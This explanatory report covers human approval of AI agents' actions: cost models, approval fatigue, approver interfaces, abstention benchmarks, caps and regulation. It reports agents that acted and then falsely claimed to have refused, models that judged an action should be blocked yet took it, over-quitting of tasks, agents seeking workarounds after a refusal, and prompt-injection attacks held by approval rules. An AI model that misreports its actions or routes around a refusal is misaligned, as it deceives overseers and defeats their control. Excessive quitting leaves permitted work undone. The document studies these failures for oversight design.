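*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement. Software blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends everything else to a person. It sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For writes to business records, the number of records and any doubt about the request matter too:

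- **Reversibility:** An internal label can go through at once, while a message to an outsider should wait.
- **Size of the loss:** A $10 refund needs less care than a $1,000 one.
- **Number of records:** A single command that moves 300 passengers to another flight can do 300 times the damage of one rebooking.
- **Doubt:** A request for "the day after tomorrow" sent just after midnight deserves a second look, as does one where several runs of the agent disagree.

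The earlier cost model can put these factors on one scale. Let p be the chance that the write is right, d the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, and L the average loss from a wrong write that goes through, after any later repair. If each review costs s, and reviewers never reject a correct write, a review is worth its cost when

(1 − p) × d × L > s

If p = 98%, d = 60% and a review costs $1, review is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds about $83, so the airline shouldn't have anyone review a $30 refund. If the request is ambiguous and p is only 80%, the threshold falls to about $8, and the same refund should wait for review.

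In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 writes a day, and 20 of them are wrong. The riskiest 100 writes contain 14 of those errors, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see.

| Writes reviewed | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| The riskiest 100 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| All 1,000 | 12 | 8 |

Reviewing the riskiest 100 of 1,000 writes catches one error for every 12 reviews, and reviewing the other 900 catches one for every 250. If the agent nearly always succeeds when it retries a rejected write, reviewing all 1,000 preserves about 60% of the benefit of retries, and reviewing only the riskiest 100 preserves about 42%.

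The benefit of reviewing only the riskiest 100 writes depends on how well the company can rank its writes by risk. A random 100 would contain only two errors on average, and reviewers would catch 1.2 of them. The comparison also assumes that reviewers stay just as attentive when they review ten times as many writes. If their catch rate fell below 42%, reviewing everything would leave more errors than reviewing the riskiest 100 carefully.

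### A replay of recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether a finer classification of writes, based on their reversibility classes, would spare people some approvals. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from τ²-bench and from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For each rule, they counted the calls at which software would have stopped to ask a person.

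| Rule | Approvals in 1,209 runs without an attack | Attackers' actions held, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Ask according to reversibility | 1,904 | 29 |

The reversibility rule triggered nine more approval requests than the plain rule, so its finer classes did not reduce the burden on reviewers. Each rule triggered about 1.6 requests per run, or roughly one for every five calls.

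The reversibility rule allows only reads, and writes that someone can undo exactly, to proceed without approval. Few writes in these runs qualified. Saving copies of files beforehand makes some edits reversible, and it removed one approval from the runs without an attack. Waghmare and Sufi did not test an approved budget for compensable writes, which might have removed more approvals.

The rule's advantage was in stopping attacks. Once the agent has read any data, the software treats a call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule held 11 additional attack actions, all because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

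Requiring approval only for severe actions would cut approval requests by 43%, but it would let through 20 of the 29 attack actions. These figures come from a replay of one model's runs, in which nobody approved or refused anything. A real refusal would have changed the rest of the run.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention.

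Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because perfectly attentive users would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands were bad.

A test with commands known to be dangerous gives better evidence. Hyrax, a website for developers, reports that people in Anthropic's test stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that judges each command, stopped 89%.

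Anthropic used the comparison to support its decision to let the classifier replace most manual approvals, so it had an interest in the result. The figures also omit how many safe commands the classifier stopped. But if reviewers in the worked example caught only 13.6% of errors, they would miss about 17 of the 20 errors even if they reviewed all 1,000 writes.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual commands with little scrutiny. The difference suggests that agents should request approval for a complete change instead of each step, although people may also reject plans over matters of taste. For a rebooking, an employee could approve the new flight, the price and the loss of the original seat together.

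Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or time pressure, and a company should not read it as growing trust in the agent.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a user who approves the command `python3 setup.py` allows whatever the script contains, but the prompt does not show the script's contents.

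Companies can reduce approval prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, where it can act without asking because its actions affect nothing outside. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Sandboxing helps less with refunds, because a refund has to move money outside the sandbox.

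### How well people judge each request

Yan had 113 adults from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included reading bank transactions and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They may have allowed some unrequested actions because they liked them. For example, 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68% of the unrequested ones. They reviewed only 18 prompts in a short session, so people would probably do worse over a full day of reviews.

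Another 35 participants first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. This group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, and when asked about one, they approved it two thirds of the time.

Fatigue doesn't explain this result, because the second group saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18. People who have set rules may feel protected and look less closely, but the experiment did not test that. Part of the group also joined after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less certain.

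### What an approver needs to see

An employee can't judge a request without the facts that make it right or wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

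They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them forbidden. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the request as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
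| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of the last step, stating the effect, is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

Better screens take longer to read. At these speeds, reviewing 1,000 requests would take about four and a half hours with the short description and nine with the best screen. Reviewing only the riskiest 100 with the best screen would take 55 minutes.

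People with more information also turned down more legitimate requests. If reviewers rejected 14.2% of the 980 correct writes in the worked example, 139 customers would wait for a second decision, which is still less trouble than undoing 139 correct bookings. Real reviewers might reject fewer, because they wouldn't expect half of the requests to be forbidden.

For the passenger's rebooking, a useful screen would show:

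- the old and new flights, with dates
- the total price, including any fee
- how long the airline can void the exchange
- that another customer may take the Friday seat at once

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that approval requests include a plain summary of the action, a colour showing how easily someone can undo it, and an option to change the details. If nobody answers, the agent should wait.

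In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and lists effects that a rollback will not restore. In a study, 37 people felt more able to recover from problems and trusted the agent more than with a chat interface. The agent's results were the same in both versions, so the study doesn't show that people made better decisions, and more trust could make them check less.

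#### Approval for one exact request

If an employee approves moving a booking to Saturday for $30 and the fare rises by $120 before the agent sends the request, the approval should no longer count. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact tool, recipient and other details, and checking again if any of them change. An approval for a refund should also be valid only once. Otherwise, an agent that resends the request with a new idempotency key could pay the customer twice.

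A refusal may need to cover more than one request. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that developers design agents to look for another way after a refusal. If an airline employee refuses a $300 refund, the agent might offer a $300 voucher instead. If the employee refused because the airline owes nothing, the software should hold the voucher too.

### Can agents decide for themselves when to stop?

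A company would need fewer human reviews if its agent held back when it should. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask a question on the other. The two tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing piece of information or contradictory records. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

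Each of 17 models attempted every task once. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but held back in only 59.1% of the cases where they should have. They were no more careful when a task would change data than when it only involved retrieving information.

Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, getting an average of 67% of pairs correct, and worst when the evidence conflicted, getting 28%. When the problem emerged during the task, 74% of the failures happened after it had already appeared in a tool's output. An AI system generated the tasks, but three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94% of them well designed.

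In 115 runs, the agent acted and then claimed to have refused. These were 2.6% of the runs in which it should have held back, and about 4% of those where the task would change data. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A company that relies on the agent's final message would conclude that the booking was untouched, so it has to check the booking record.

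If an agent holds back in 59% of the cases where it should, it acts as a check that catches 59% of these errors before the write. It won't catch an ordinary slip such as the Sunday booking, because it detects no problem with the request.

#### Telling agents to quit

Instructions can make agents more cautious. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, such as making bank transfers and operating smart locks, in which the user's request left out something important. One version of the instructions did not mention quitting, one said the agent could quit, and one said it must quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

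Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The firm instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Models differed greatly in how they responded to the firm instruction:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.2% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
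| GPT-5 | 11.8% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Claude 4 Sonnet could quit nearly three quarters of its tasks and remain as helpful as before because its helpfulness score was already too low to fall much, and every task was risky by design. On ordinary requests, an agent that quit this often would leave most of the work to staff, and the pairs in AgentAbstain would show this problem.

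A model may also correctly judge that an action should be blocked and choose it anyway. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found such cases in three open-weight models. When they altered the models' internal activity in ways that pushed the verdict strongly towards "block", the choice of action shifted less than 11% as much as it did under direct intervention. A company that asks an agent whether a write is allowed should therefore have ordinary code read the answer and hold the write if the answer is "no".

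### Caps, delays and audits

A spending cap limits the damage from errors that nobody notices. Suppose an airline's software lets the agent refund up to $100 without approval. The agent could still split a $310 refund into four payments, or repeat a $90 mistake for 500 customers and cost the airline $45,000. The airline therefore also needs caps on refunds per customer and per day, though no cap makes a wrong refund easier to recover.

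With a delay, the agent submits a write and the software carries it out later. Until then, anyone with access to the queue can cancel it. This suits credit card refunds, which can usually wait overnight, but not booking the last seat on a Saturday flight. A delay is useless if nobody checks the queue. The airline could immediately tell the customer the amount and date of the refund, which gives the person most likely to notice an underpayment a chance to object.

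Random audits cover the writes that go through without review. In the worked example, the 900 lower-risk writes contain six errors a day. If an employee checks 50 of them at random each day, the sample will contain about ten errors over 30 days, of which the employee finds six. The audits repair very few errors, but they show the company whether its ranking is missing errors and whether the errors have a common cause, such as an outdated rule in the agent's instructions.

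The reviewers need checking too. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take. An employee who approves 300 requests in ten minutes spends an average of two seconds on each, far less than the 16 seconds that volunteers needed for even a short description. A company could also add known errors to the queue, use software to stop them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.

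IMDA also advises companies to define who is responsible for what, internally and with their suppliers. For example, a company should name the employee who cancels a mistaken refund when the agent can't, and decide who answers approval requests at night.

### The EU AI Act and Singapore's framework

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance, and people who can stop the system or reverse its output still cannot recall a sent email or an instant payment.

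These duties do not apply yet. A regulation amending the act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start date for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that rebooks flights.

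Singapore's framework is not legally binding. The government launched it in January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. It advises companies to identify points where a person must approve the agent's work, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and its examples include deleting a database and paying more than a set amount. It also acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. For irreversible writes, this advice is more useful than Article 14's general duties because a person decides before the agent acts.

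### When approval costs more than it saves

Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It bases this on *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its study of how people use its agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

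Interrupting an agent works well for code, which people can test and restore from an earlier version, but it comes too late for a payment that has already gone through. Anthropic notes that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in the study, and that people may find it harder to check an agent's work in other fields.

The study also suggests that requiring approval only for irreversible actions would add little work. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, which Anthropic considers an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

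The 0.8% share is far below the 57% given earlier for tools that change something, partly because it also counts reads. The share of tasks that contain an irreversible call is higher. If each call independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 15% of tasks with 20 calls contain at least one. An agent that handles refunds all day would make irreversible calls far more often.

An employee who sends a refund to the wrong customer can't recall it any more easily than an agent can, so the agent's errors should be compared with those of the staff who would otherwise do the work. If staff would make 15 errors in 1,000 changes, the agent in the worked example does worse without review, with 20 errors, but better when someone reviews the riskiest 100 changes, which leaves 11.6 errors.

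Many errors also cost less than preventing them would. Suppose 15 of the agent's 20 daily errors are refunds that are $10 too high, costing the airline $150 a day. If each review costs $1 and reviews catch 60% of errors, checking 1,000 refunds a day would cost $1,000 and save $90. The airline would do better to set a cap, audit a sample and accept the loss.

If an employee takes three minutes to change a booking, 1,000 changes take 50 hours. Approving them on the best of the four screens takes about nine hours. An airline that reviewed every change would still save most of the labour, but a passenger who writes at 3 a.m. would have to wait for someone to come to work, and the Saturday seat might be gone by then.
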